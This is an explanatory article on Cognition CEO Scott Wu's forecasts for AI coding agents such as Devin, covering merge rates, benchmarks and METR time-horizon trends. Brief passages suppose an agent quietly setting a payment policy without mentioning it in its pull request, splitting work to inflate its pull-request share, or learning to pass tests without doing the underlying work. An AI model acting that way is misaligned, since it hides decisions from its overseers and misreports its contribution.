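# Scott Wu on how fast AI agents will automate software engineering

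## Scott Wu, Devin and what he means by automation

Scott Wu is an American entrepreneur and former competitive programmer who runs Cognition, the San Francisco company that makes the AI software engineer Devin. He grew up in Louisiana and won three gold medals at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a yearly programming contest for school students. According to Stripe's *Cognition CEO Scott Wu on the evolution of AI coding agents*, he founded his first company, the networking service Lunchclub, in 2017 and left it in 2022. He then started Cognition with Steven Hao and Walden Yan, and announced Devin on 12 March 2024. Wu has since predicted in interviews which engineering tasks AI will take over, in what order and how fast.

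Wu also sells the product whose progress he forecasts. Cognition's funding announcement, *Do it all with Devin* (September 2026), reports a valuation of $48 billion and an annual revenue rate of almost $900 million, up from $492 million at the previous round in May. Wu therefore sees a great deal of usage data, but he has a financial incentive to interpret it optimistically.

### From request to merged pull request

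Devin is an agent, an AI system that receives a task and carries out many steps on its own, such as reading files, running code and correcting errors. In *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, Wu (2024) wrote that Devin has a command line, a code editor and a web browser inside an isolated computer, which he described as everything a human would need for the work.

An engineer starts a job by tagging Devin in a chat channel such as Slack or by assigning it a ticket, a short description of a bug or a wanted change in the team's tracker. According to Cognition's *Meet Devin, your team's autonomous software engineer*, the current version reads the thread and starts its own virtual machine, where it can build and test the program. For a bug, it first tries to reproduce the failure. Then it edits the code and runs it, and if something breaks, it reads the error message and tries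 again. Once the result works, Devin opens a pull request, which is a proposed set of code changes. Automatic tests run on the proposal, and an engineer reads the changed lines and either merges them into the project or replies with corrections for Devin to work on.

In one of Wu's demonstrations from March 2024, Devin fixed a logarithm bug in SymPy, a Python algebra library. It set up the environment, reproduced the bug, and wrote and tested a fix. The bug came from SWE-bench, a benchmark that scores systems on a fixed set of real issues from open-source projects. Devin resolved 13.86% of the issues in a random quarter of the benchmark. The best earlier system had resolved 1.96%.

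In August 2025, Stripe co-founder John Collison interviewed Wu on his podcast, Cheeky Pint. In the 2024 announcement, Wu had thanked Collison for his support. Collison asked how large companies could be comfortable giving an agent enough access to be useful. Wu replied that they already had the safeguards. Teams review pull requests and run automatic tests because people make mistakes too, he said, and Devin's work goes through the same checks. He added that Cognition advises against giving Devin access to a company's live database.

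Code completion works on a much smaller unit. As the engineer types in a code editor (IDE), a tool such as the original GitHub Copilot suggests the next few words or lines, which the engineer accepts or ignores. Wu compared this to speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a small model draft text and a large one check it, since checking text is faster than writing it. He said the human is the large, expensive model. The engineer has to stay at the keyboard, whereas someone who delegates a ticket can leave and come back to a finished change. Wu treats completion and delegation as ends of a spectrum. In September 2025 he placed Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line agent, somewhere in the middle, because it took many steps by itself but was designed for the engineer to check in more often and did not carry the work through to a pull request.

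### Decisions and execution

Wu bases his forecasts on a distinction between two kinds of engineering work, using terms that the computer scientist Fred Brooks introduced to the field in the 1980s. Essential complexity, in Wu's usage, is the logic of what the software should do. It consists of decisions, from large ones such as which architecture to choose to tiny ones such as what the program should do if an account balance falls below zero. Accidental complexity is everything else the software needs to run, such as the standard functions for creating, reading, updating and deleting records, which every programmer knows must be there and nobody needs to think about.

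Wu told Collison that decisions are the core of the job, but that before AI coding tools engineers spent 80% or 90% of their time on routine implementation. He cited no survey, so the figure is best read as an experienced programmer's impression. If machines take over a share *s* of someone's working time without needing any human attention, that person gets through the old workload 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast, which is five times as fast at 80% and ten times at 90%. Any further gain would require agents to make decisions as well, or people to make them faster.

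In Every's *Cognition’s CEO on What Comes After Code*, the transcript of a September 2025 episode of the podcast AI & I, Wu worked through the example of a small feature meant for only some of a product's users. One group already has something similar on the screen, which the new version must replace, while another has never seen anything like it and needs an introduction.

| Step | Who does it | Kind of work |
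|---|---|---|
| Choose which users get the feature | Engineer | Decision |
| Settle what each group will see | Engineer, while the agent points out awkward cases | Decision |
| Write the specification | Engineer and agent together | Mixed |
| Write the code and test it | Agent alone | Execution |
| Read the changes, then merge or send back | Engineer | Checking |

The agent also helps with the decision steps. Wu imagines it searching the code during the conversation and reporting cases the engineer overlooked. The engineer still has the authority to choose, but much of the thinking may come from the agent. Checking the code doesn't fit well into either of Wu's categories. It takes an engineer's time even when the code is right and there is nothing left to decide, so handing over 80% of the work saves somewhat less than 80% of the hours.

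A harder case starts from Wu's example of the negative balance. Suppose a customer reports that a payment page crashes, and an engineer hands the ticket to an agent. Reproducing the crash and tracing it to a balance below zero is execution, but the repair requires a decision. The program could refuse the payment, let the account go into debt or ask the customer to add money. Any of these would stop the crash and could pass a test that checks only for crashes. The ticket looked routine, and nobody could have known when assigning it that it involved a choice about how the business treats its customers.

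The agent can stop and ask, which takes time. It can pick an option and mention it in the pull request, where the outcome depends on how carefully the reviewer reads. Or it can pick one and not mention it. In a May 2025 interview on Lenny's Podcast, reproduced in Refound's *Scott Wu*, Wu advises customers to give Devin "tasks, not problems", meaning clearly defined work. The engineer then has to separate decisions from execution in advance, which works only for decisions the engineer can foresee. The agent has to recognize the others when it reaches them. Wu told Every that Cognition wants Devin to predict its own confidence and trains models for such skills. Shao (2026) reports in *Cognition launches Devin Bots, a persistent software development agent* that the company's newest product, which manages teams of Devin agents over days or weeks, contacts people when it needs a decision. Neither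 measure fully covers the payment page, where an agent could be entirely confident in its repair without noticing that it had set a policy.

Difficulty does not mark the boundary either. Cognition tests models on a monitoring dashboard that will not start because the server has the wrong version of some package. Finding the cause takes several rounds of reading errors and guessing, and it can stump a junior engineer for an afternoon. It is still execution in Wu's sense, because everyone agrees on what a working dashboard looks like. His distinction sorts individual acts fairly well, but it works less well for dividing up an engineer's week, because small decisions come up during routine work. The 80–90% is probably too high as an estimate of what people can hand over without checking.

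### Percentages, tractors and AGI

When Collison asked for his timeline to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do whatever a person can, Wu answered, "I think we have AGI." He quickly called the answer a bit facetious and said he expected steady improvement, with no sudden shift for at least the next few years. A month later he told Dan Shipper, Every's chief executive, that ten years earlier people would have asked an AGI to converse like a human, solve hard technical problems and act in the world. AI had since done all of this to a first approximation, he argued, including gold-medal results at the mathematics and informatics olympiads. He was therefore judging AI by older definitions of AGI, not making a forecast. He granted that people still do a great deal that AI does not, and he doubts that there is a single cutoff for AGI.

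Shipper's own definition was that AGI has arrived when it is profitable never to switch an agent off. Wu thought that was fair but was wary of using economic value as the measure, because what an agent earns depends on how easily another can replace it. If everyone has an agent, the agents compete with each other.

He was more critical of definitions under which AGI "does 80 percent of knowledge work", because people do the work that machines don't, so the work being measured changes as automation proceeds. Using the tractor as an example, he said humans now do far less than 20% of the work that people did a thousand years ago. Automation therefore passed the 80% threshold long ago, but nobody calls the tractor AGI.

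The argument holds against any percentage given without a list of tasks. If the list is whatever people currently spend their hours on, the automated share stays close to zero however good the machines become, because a task drops off the list once a machine takes it over. Fixing the list at a particular date solves this problem and makes the share well defined. Wu himself used a fixed list for the tractor, and again when he imagined technology that does 99.99% of the work and makes people 10,000 times faster, which is the formula above with *s* = 0.9999.

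Without that fix, his view is hard to falsify. If people always move on to whatever work remains, then busy engineers are consistent with both slow and very fast automation. The line between decisions and execution is also loose, since anything an agent learns to do can be called execution afterward. Cognition's own descriptions have shifted in this way. In the May 2025 interview, which Lenny Distilled's *Scott Wu* excerpts, Wu said Devin would turn engineers from bricklayers into architects, with the human still able to do "the full specification". By September 2026 Cognition still described architects, but their role had narrowed to setting goals and priorities, while agents started work unprompted and computing budgets were allocated automatically. Two months later Wu told Shao that software was becoming self-driving, though "it's always up to the human where we're driving to".

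Wu's practical answer on measurement is to compare the time taken for whole tasks. He told Collison that nobody can say how many hours an engineer saved by accepting 238 completions in a week, but a team usually knows roughly how long a ticket or a migration (moving existing code to a new language, version or platform) would have taken by hand. When an agent does the whole job and the engineer reviews it in five minutes, the comparison is easy. This amounts to a fixed list of tasks, with the hours estimated beforehand. In July 2026 he made a similar argument against companies that ranked engineers by how many tokens they used (the units of text for which AI providers charge). Rogelberg (2026), in *Cognition CEO says tech companies got ‘carried away’ with token leaderboards*, quotes him as preferring to rank people by "how much output they're actually producing", though he did not specify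 a unit of output in that remark.

The objection doesn't apply to some of his forecasts, which name a quantity and a date. *Inside Devin*, from Lenny's Newsletter, reports that in May 2025 Devin produced a quarter of Cognition's pull requests and the company expected it to produce half by the end of the year. Anyone with access to Cognition's code can count the pull requests, although an agent that splits its work into many small ones would raise its share without doing more. Wu's August 2025 estimate that engineers will stop looking at code in most circumstances within two to four years also has a threshold and a deadline, as does his forecast of a 16- to 64-fold gain in a single year. His September 2025 guess that editors and agents would coexist for about three more years is less precise, because he conceded that the border between the two is unclear. His prediction that there will be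 "way more" engineers has no number, and he defined engineering on Invest Like The Best as telling a computer what you want it to do, so almost anyone with a computer could count as an engineer.

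## From migrations to bug fixes, features and whole projects

Wu gave his fullest account of the order in which agents take over engineering work in a June 2025 talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair, a conference for developers who build with AI. According to AI Engineer's *Devin 2.0 and the Future of SWE* (2025), an edited write-up of the talk, Devin started with repetitive migrations and small fixes. It moved on to bugs that involve many files, then to tasks the engineer had not fully worked out, and by June to whole backlogs of tickets. Each step took a few months. Wu predicted that entire projects would come next.

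### Migrations

Customers first used Devin widely to apply one procedure to many files, for example to convert a program from JavaScript to TypeScript or upgrade it to a newer version of Java. The upgrade guide may spell out the steps, but someone still has to adapt them to each file. The agent mainly needed to follow instructions reliably. In Wu's example of a 10,000-file migration, an agent that gets the routine steps right every time is more useful than one that occasionally solves something hard. Cognition built Playbooks, in which a user writes out the procedure, and a memory that carries corrections from one file to the next.

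Devin was much less reliable at fixing bugs. In March 2024 it solved 79 of 570 issues (13.86%) from SWE-bench, a benchmark of 2,294 issues from popular Python projects, each with the change that resolved it. The system under test receives the description of an issue and the code as it stood at the time. It succeeds if the project's tests pass after its edit, including at least one that failed before. Cognition gave Devin up to 45 minutes per issue and no human help, according to its *SWE-bench technical report* (2024). Devin solved 23% of a sample of 100 issues where it could see the final tests in advance, so part of the difficulty was working out what would count as a fix. Flaws in the benchmark also contributed, since at least one test required the exact wording of an error message that the issue did not give.

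Wu said on Cheeky Pint in August 2025 that customers who measured their own migration projects saw gains of roughly 8 to 15 times, because their engineers only had to review the code. Cognition's *Devin's 2025 Performance Review* gives examples in that range. When a large bank was migrating hundreds of thousands of files from a proprietary data-processing framework, Devin took 3–4 hours per file, compared with 30–40 for engineers. In a Java upgrade, Devin took a fourteenth of the time an engineer took per repository (a project's store of code). Cognition's *More Devins in More Places* (May 2026) reports that Mercedes-Benz cut a modernization project from eight months to eight days.

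Cognition chose these examples, which compare how long the work takes with and without Devin. The labor saved is different, because it depends on how long people spend checking and repairing the result. A file that takes the agent three hours might need five minutes of an engineer's time or a whole day.

### From one file to many

By late summer 2024 Devin was taking on contained bugs and small features, usually in one or two files, which Wu compared to work for an intern. His example was moving the selected repositories to the top of a menu. Even for an edit this small, Devin needed a working copy of the project in a test environment where it could run the automatic checks. Cognition let Devin save a prepared machine as a snapshot and reload it for the next task.

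In the autumn, Devin moved on to bugs whose cause lies somewhere other than the symptom described in the report. Fixing one may take hundreds of lines across several files, and missing one of the files can make the fix wrong. Devin had made this kind of mistake on SWE-bench when asked to add an option to every dataset loader in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. It edited several loaders correctly but missed two. Devin now had to understand how the parts of a codebase connect, which it could learn from tools that trace where a function is used and from the record of earlier changes. Wu linked this step to Devin's general release in December 2024.

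Early users found Devin much less dependable than this timeline suggests. Answer.AI's *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (January 2025) reports 3 successes, 14 failures and 3 inconclusive results in 20 tasks. Two of the successes were new programs, one that copied data from the note-taking service Notion into Google Sheets and a small planet tracker. The third was research for a chat bot. Devin succeeded at none of the nine tasks that involved existing code.

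The team gave several reasons. Devin wrote needlessly complicated code and got stuck in technical dead ends. It could not work with nbdev, a notebook-based programming tool that several of the projects used, even with the documentation. It spent more than a day trying to deploy several applications in a way the hosting service did not support. One team member worked through Devin's attempts at a feature for several hours, then gave up and wrote the feature by hand in about 90 minutes. The team found no pattern that predicted which tasks would work.

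One of the failures was a migration of a single Python project to nbdev, which suggests that migrations suit agents largely because they are repetitive. When the same procedure applies to thousands of files, an engineer can correct the instructions on the first few and reuse them on the rest, which a one-off conversion doesn't allow.

An engineer at the AI company Liquid AI had a similar start. *Testing Devin* (2024) records one full success and one partial success in ten tasks, for $212. Four months later the engineer was paying $500 a month to use Devin on personal projects. *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025) compares using Devin to having three to five interns, although it still failed when tasks became slightly more complex. The engineer put the limit at about five because a person has to finish the work and can only keep up with so much of it.

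### Why customer reports and trials disagree

A calculation with illustrative numbers shows how the customers' gains and Answer.AI's failures can both be real. Suppose a person takes 40 minutes to convert a file by hand and 5 minutes to review one that an agent has converted. If every attempt is usable, the gain is 8-fold. If people have to redo a share *f* of the files by hand, they spend an average of 5 + 40*f* minutes per file, and the gain is 40/(5 + 40*f*). The last column assumes they also spend 20 minutes trying to fix each failed attempt before giving up.

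| Share redone by hand | Human minutes per file | Gain | Gain with 20 minutes of rescue per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 20% | 13 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 25 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 85% | 39 | 1.03 | 0.7 |

In Answer.AI's trial, 85% of the tasks did not clearly succeed. At that rate the agent provides almost no gain, and it slows people down if they put any serious effort into rescuing failed tasks. A customer with a well-tested Playbook may get results close to those in the top row.

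The same formula shows how low the failure rate must be for Wu's claim to hold. If someone has to redo each failure in full, the gain cannot exceed 1/*f*, however fast the review is. An 8-fold gain therefore requires fewer than one failure in eight, and a 15-fold gain fewer than one in fifteen. A team could plausibly reach such rates with a procedure it has refined over thousands of files, but nothing in the early trials suggests that Devin came close to them on mixed work.

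Preparation time also favors large migrations. If writing good instructions takes an eight-hour day, that adds about three seconds per file over 10,000 files. For a single 40-minute task, writing the instructions would take twelve times as long as the work. A team can also measure the failure rate on the first hundred files and stop if it is too high. Customers who stopped are unlikely to appear in Cognition's review, so its examples probably overstate the typical gain even for migrations.

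### Unclear tasks and backlogs

By spring 2025 customers were bringing tasks they could not yet specify. Speeding up a slow function, for example, means first measuring where the time goes, and improving error handling requires someone to decide what the program should do in each case. The agent had to help a person explore the code before the work began. Cognition released DeepWiki, which documents a codebase and answers questions about it, and a search tool for investigating a particular part of the code. The engineer asks questions until the change is clear, then hands the task to Devin. Wu suggested that people might follow 10–20% of such a task closely and leave the rest to Devin.

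To take on a backlog in June, Devin had to find the right repository for each ticket and judge whether the ticket was clear enough to start. The new ability was therefore knowing when to ask, and Answer.AI's impossible deployment shows what happens without it. In May 2025 Cognition had released Devin 2.1, which reports its confidence in a task as green, yellow or red. Devin also had to test its own work more thoroughly, because otherwise an engineer who delegated ten tickets would get back ten unchecked changes.

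Cognition's own performance review, which Yuan and Chen (2026), in *Cognition*, date to November 2025, reports that Devin did best on clearly specified tasks with checkable results that would take a junior engineer four to eight hours. It could not complete an ambiguous project using its own judgment, and it usually did worse when people added instructions after it had started. The spring 2025 step therefore worked only if the exploring was finished before the coding began. The review also estimates that coding takes only 20% of engineering time, so Wu's figure of 80–90% for routine implementation can be right only if it covers a good deal of work besides writing code.

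Over the same period, Wu described Devin as increasingly senior, starting with "high school CS student". By August 2025 he was calling it a junior engineer and said that Cognition might soon have to upgrade its internal "junior dev" benchmark to "senior dev". The November review rated Devin senior at understanding code and junior at execution. In May 2026 TechCrunch's *Cognition’s Scott Wu says AI coding agents shouldn’t replace humans* (2026) quoted him calling it "somewhere between a junior and a mid-level engineer", depending on the task. That is at most one level higher than nine months earlier. These labels average over very uneven abilities, though. Wu said in August 2025 that Devin combined encyclopedic knowledge with some terrible decisions.

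### How often projects merge Devin's work

The review reports that 67% of Devin's pull requests were merged, up from 34% a year earlier. Outsiders can run a similar count on GitHub, which hosts most open-source projects. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025), in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, collected 456,535 pull requests by five agents in a dataset called AIDev. In projects with more than 500 stars (which GitHub users give to projects that interest them), maintainers accepted 48.9% of Devin's pull requests and 76.8% of people's. The agents lagged furthest behind people on features, bug fixes and performance improvements.

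Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, selected 7,156 closed pull requests from AIDev that someone other than the creator had reviewed or commented on. Across all five agents, the merge rate depended heavily on the type of task:

| Type of task | Merge rate |
|---|---|
| Routine upkeep | 84.0% |
| Documentation | 82.1% |
| Restructuring existing code | 71.2% |
| New features | 66.1% |
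| Bug fixes | 66.0% |
| Tests | 61.5% |
| Performance improvements | 55.4% |

This fits the general direction of Wu's sequence, in which routine work comes before open-ended work, except for Devin's results on bug fixes. Projects merged only 45.6% of its fixes, compared with 83.0% for OpenAI's Codex and 80.4% for the coding tool Cursor. Small fixes were the second step in Wu's account, yet months later more than half of Devin's fixes in this sample were still not merged. The weakness was specific to Devin or to the bugs people gave it, since other agents did well in the same category.

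Devin was also the only agent whose merge rate rose consistently, by 0.77 percentage points a week over 32 weeks, from about 60% to about 80%. Meanwhile, the share of features among its tasks grew, so a shift to easier work does not explain the rise. But the rate varied a lot from week to week, and the linear trend accounts for only about a third of that variation. Pinna and colleagues pooled Devin's pull requests from 19 May to 30 July 2025 and found a merge rate of 68.0%.

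*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) found that maintainers of popular Python projects had merged 512 of Devin's 1,355 closed pull requests, or 38%. Amplifying (2026), which tracks agents' public activity, counted 38,374 merges out of 63,599 pull requests in the summer of 2026, or 60%.

| Source | Pull requests counted | Period | Devin's merge rate |
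|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Projects with over 500 stars | December 2024 – June 2025 | 48.9% |
| Pinna and colleagues | Closed, with outside review or comment | December 2024 – July 2025 | 61.6% |
| Mazloomzadeh and colleagues | Closed, popular Python projects | November 2024 – November 2025 | 37.8% |
| Cognition | Company's own count | 2025 | 67% |
| Amplifying | Public GitHub | June – August 2026 | 60.3% |

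The choice of projects matters as much as the date, so the table cannot show whether Devin improved between 2025 and 2026. The merge rate could stay flat even if Devin improved, because people give a better agent harder tasks.

A merge also doesn't show that anyone examined the code. In Amplifying's count, 95.1% of Devin's merged pull requests had no review record on GitHub, although a developer may have read some of them without leaving one. A merge doesn't show how much a person corrected first or how long that took, and the gain in the worked example depends on this.

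The evidence on how agents' code fares after it is merged is mixed. Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, followed merged code for up to three weeks. Code written by people was more likely to survive unchanged than code from any agent, though the differences were small. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with the same number by people and found that the agents' were no more likely to introduce bugs. Both results can be true because developers change code to improve its style or design as well as to fix bugs.

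### Whole projects

Cognition has since built a benchmark based on maintainers' judgment. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks developed with maintainers of 36 open-source projects, who spent more than 40 hours on each task. The benchmark was partly a response to experiments by the evaluation group METR, in which models with high SWE-bench scores often wrote changes that maintainers would not accept. FrontierCode therefore grades scope, style and the quality of tests as well as correctness. A change scores zero if it has any flaw that would lead the maintainer to reject it. At launch in June 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set, 34.3% on the hardest 100 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50.

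Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 on 27 October 2026. The next month, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest of the models it compared. Scores from different versions of the benchmark are not directly comparable, so this result does not show how much models improved after June. FrontierCode also tests models rather than Devin as a product. Its short task descriptions make it a reasonable test of backlog work, where the agent must infer what a maintainer wants, but each task is a single change.

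Cognition launched Devin Bots for whole projects on 17 November 2026. It already had MultiDevin, in which one managing agent directs up to ten others. Yuan and Chen describe MultiDevin as best suited to isolated pieces of work that people can check separately. A Bot is meant to handle work whose parts depend on each other. In Shao's example, someone asks for an Android version of an iPhone app. The Bot divides the job among Devin agents and keeps the Android app current as the iPhone version changes, over days or weeks.

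The launch came 17 months after Wu named entire projects as the next step, but it does not show that the product works reliably. Cognition reported that usage among dozens of early customers grew tenfold in two weeks, which is a measure of demand, not of how many projects the Bots completed. Failures also waste more time at this scale. A bad file in a migration takes up 40 minutes of someone's time in the worked example, while a wrong design choice early in a project can spoil weeks of later work.

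The closest benchmark is FrontierSWE, which is unrelated to FrontierCode. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes 34 tasks, such as rewriting the version-control program git in another programming language, with up to 20 hours for each attempt. These tasks are much larger than a ticket, but they have a fixed goal and end within a day, whereas a Bot has to keep working while the people around it change their minds.

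## Reasoning models and the forecast of a 16- to 64-fold gain in a year

Wu attributes the pace of this progress largely to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training rewards results that pass a check. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are its best-known product. On Cheeky Pint in August 2025, he described the method's ideal form as "the ability to solve any benchmark". He thought the field was approaching that ideal faster than most people had expected. Once it got there, he thought, the hard part would be deciding what the benchmark should contain.

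### From running code to "any benchmark"

Wu told Every that code has "a much cleaner feedback loop" than other work, because a computer can run the program and version control records every earlier change. A model can therefore attempt the same task many times while a program scores each attempt. Training then makes the model more likely to take the steps used in successful attempts.

This only works if some attempts succeed. A model that solves a task 5% of the time has a 96% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts (1 − 0.95⁶⁴). If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, the chance is 0.6%, and there are almost no successes to reward in training. In Cognition's *A review of OpenAI’s o1 and how we evaluate coding agents* (2024), for example, Devin usually failed the monitoring-dashboard test, which the company rated medium difficulty, but it could learn from the occasional success.

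Someone also has to write the check that determines whether the agent completed the task. In the version of the dashboard task that Wu described to Every, the agent must report what the dashboard shows, which it can only do by getting the dashboard to run. In the more elaborate 2024 version, a second agent logged in, counted the graphs and checked that a power gauge showed a value within 10% of 170 kilowatts. Both checks work because the designer knows the right answer in advance. Wu conceded that in a customer's system, an agent could get the dashboard running with a wrong number on it, and it would be hard to tell.

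For Wu, defining a benchmark therefore means specifying the tools, decisions and criteria for success for each kind of work. He estimated that software alone has hundreds of workflows, such as tracing a fault through logs in the monitoring service Datadog or maintaining programs in COBOL, a language from 1959. Some criteria for success are hard to write down. A test can show that a new feature runs, but a company may need months to decide whether it was worth building.

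Dan Shipper asked whether a model trained on the dashboard task would fail once the dashboard software changed. Wu said that depends on what the model learns from the task. Memorized version numbers go out of date, but the habit of reading the documentation and the error log carries over to other problems. The claim about "any benchmark" is therefore weaker than it sounds, because a model could learn to pass every test people write and still do poorly at the work those tests represent.

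### What reasoning models added

Cognition tried OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, shortly before their release in September 2024. To isolate their effect, it used Devin-Base, a simplified version of Devin without Cognition's own specially trained models. Replacing GPT-4o with the o1 models in key parts of the system significantly raised the score on cognition-golden, an internal benchmark. In one task, Devin hit an error that mentioned only a package called emoji. The fix was to install an older version of the package, as explained on a different library's project page. Devin often made mistakes here with GPT-4o, but with o1-preview it consistently found the answer online.

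The new models were also several times slower. Migrations mainly require following highly prescriptive instructions, and o1-preview did this less consistently. The production version of Devin scored highest, at 74.2%. It used models trained on Cognition's own data and had not yet fully adopted o1. This result fits Wu's view that data from real work matters, although the production version also differed from Devin-Base in other ways.

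METR's analysis of failed runs gives some idea of what had changed. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found that a 2023 version of GPT-4 kept repeating a failed action in 12 of 31 unsuccessful runs, compared with 2 of 32 for o1. But o1 gave up too early in 16 runs, twice as many as GPT-4. The comparison is rough because o1's failures came from harder tasks.

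A month after the o1 tests, Cognition saw a bigger improvement from Claude Sonnet 3.6, which was not a reasoning model. Wu said in Anthropic's *Building an autonomous AI engineer* that it brought the biggest leap the company had seen on its benchmark of complete engineering tasks. Cognition's engineers began merging 3.5 times as many pull requests per week because they could give Devin many more kinds of work.

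The figure comes from a customer interview published by the model's maker, and it counts pull requests regardless of size. It is still evidence against crediting reasoning models with all the progress in 2024. It is weaker evidence against crediting reinforcement learning with all of it, since developers can also use it to train models that answer directly.

### Two doubling times

Wu took the numbers for his forecast from METR's work on time horizons. Kwa and colleagues timed skilled people on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, then ran AI agents on the same tasks, about eight times each. For each agent they fitted a curve:

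P(success) = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task and *h* is the agent's time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts the result to a probability. When *t* equals *h*, the probability of success is 50%. The horizon measures task difficulty in human working time, so a two-hour horizon does not mean the agent runs for two hours.

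The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. It doubled every 207 days on average (95% confidence interval 166–240), which is the seven-month rate Wu cited in his June 2025 talk. For coding, he gave a doubling time of 70 days.

A doubling time of *d* days means a gain of 2^(365/*d*) per year. Doubling every seven months therefore gives a 3.3-fold gain, and doubling every 70 days gives a 37-fold gain. Wu spoke of four to six doublings a year, which is a 16- to 64-fold gain.

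AI Engineer points out that METR's slower rate already covers software. The two rates differ because they come from different tasks and periods. Kwa and colleagues calculated the 70-day doubling time as a side check, using models from late 2023 through 2024 on SWE-bench Verified, a screened subset of the SWE-bench issues. On METR's own tasks, the 2024 models gave a doubling time of 143 days.

The 70-day figure is weaker because it relies on annotators' estimates of how long each fix would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code. For the easiest issues, METR's contractors needed more time than the annotators had estimated. Weak models mostly solve easy issues, so their horizons came out too short, which made the later growth look too steep.

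An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Suppose an early model has a horizon of 5 minutes by the annotators' estimates but 20 minutes by the clock, and a model released 320 days later reaches two hours by both. The horizon would have grown 24-fold by the estimates, doubling every 70 days, but only 6-fold by the clock, doubling every 124 days.

Wu also said that agents had already been improving 16- to 64-fold a year for a couple of years. METR (2026), which re-estimated the horizons on a larger set of 228 tasks, does not support this. It estimates a horizon of 3.5 minutes for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and 121 minutes for o3, a 35-fold gain in 25 months. At 16-fold a year, the low end of Wu's range, the gain would have been more than 256-fold. Nearly all of the growth came after November 2023, when the horizon grew about 11-fold a year.

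Part of that growth was also easier to achieve than it looks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller step than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A forecaster extrapolating from 2024 had reason to expect slower growth afterward.

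### The forecast a year later

For the twelve months after June 2025, Wu predicted another 16- to 64-fold increase in how much coding work agents could do. He did not say how to measure the increase, but he had derived the range from time horizons, so they are the natural test. METR's highest time-horizon estimate for a model available at the time is 121 minutes, for o3, with a range of 74 to 201 minutes. The table projects that estimate forward by one year.

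| Doubling time | Where the rate comes from | Gain in a year | Projected horizon, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | METR, models since 2019 | 3.3 | 7 hours |
| 131 days | METR's re-estimate, models since 2023 | 6.9 | 14 hours |
| 3.6 months | Press reports of METR's November 2026 update | 10 | 20 hours |
| 3 months | Wu, four doublings | 16 | 32 hours |
| 70 days | SWE-bench Verified | 37 | 75 hours |
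| 2 months | Wu, six doublings | 64 | 129 hours |

One measurement from before the forecast's deadline is for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) puts the model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That is a 6-fold gain in ten months. Wu's forecast implied 20 to 65 hours by then, so the central estimate falls short, but the interval is too wide to rule out his forecast.

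When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* began to carry a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The bottom of Wu's range was 32 hours. METR's task set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the next update in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, with new tasks, some of them much longer and more open-ended. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. Forty hours is 20 times o3's horizon, but METR reported that figure 17 months after Wu's talk and used a different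 set of tasks.

Growth rates are a better comparison than individual horizons because they are less sensitive to errors in human completion times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, varied how METR's analysis treats those times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. A systematic error in the times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Shortening the 3.6-month doubling time by 10% gives 13-fold growth a year, still below Wu's range. METR's January 2026 estimate of an 89-day doubling time for models since 2024 gives 17-fold, just inside it. The low end of the forecast was therefore roughly right or a near miss, while the upper half was much too high.

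Other forecasts were too low. In January 2026 Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. Within two months she called her forecasts much too conservative. The seven-month trend, which many people treated as the cautious choice, was off by about the same factor as the 70-day trend.

GPT-6 Astra also hints at how much reasoning contributes now. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its horizon at roughly 15 to 40 minutes when it must answer without writing out any reasoning, which is less than a sixtieth of a working week. The two figures come from different tasks, and agents can also use tools and test their work, so reasoning accounts for only part of the gap.

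A longer horizon does not translate directly into saved engineering time. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons were four to six times shorter at an 80% success rate than at 50%. They also found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as regular maintainers to do tasks on METR's own code. At that ratio, a task that takes a contractor 12 hours would take a maintainer 40 minutes to 2.4 hours. Models also did worse on messier tasks, although they improved about as fast on those as on tidy ones.

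### The best competitive programmer

Wu's prediction about programming contests is easier to check. The host of Invest Like the Best says in the December 2024 episode *Building Cognition* that Wu thought AI would surpass the world's best competitive programmer within one to two years.

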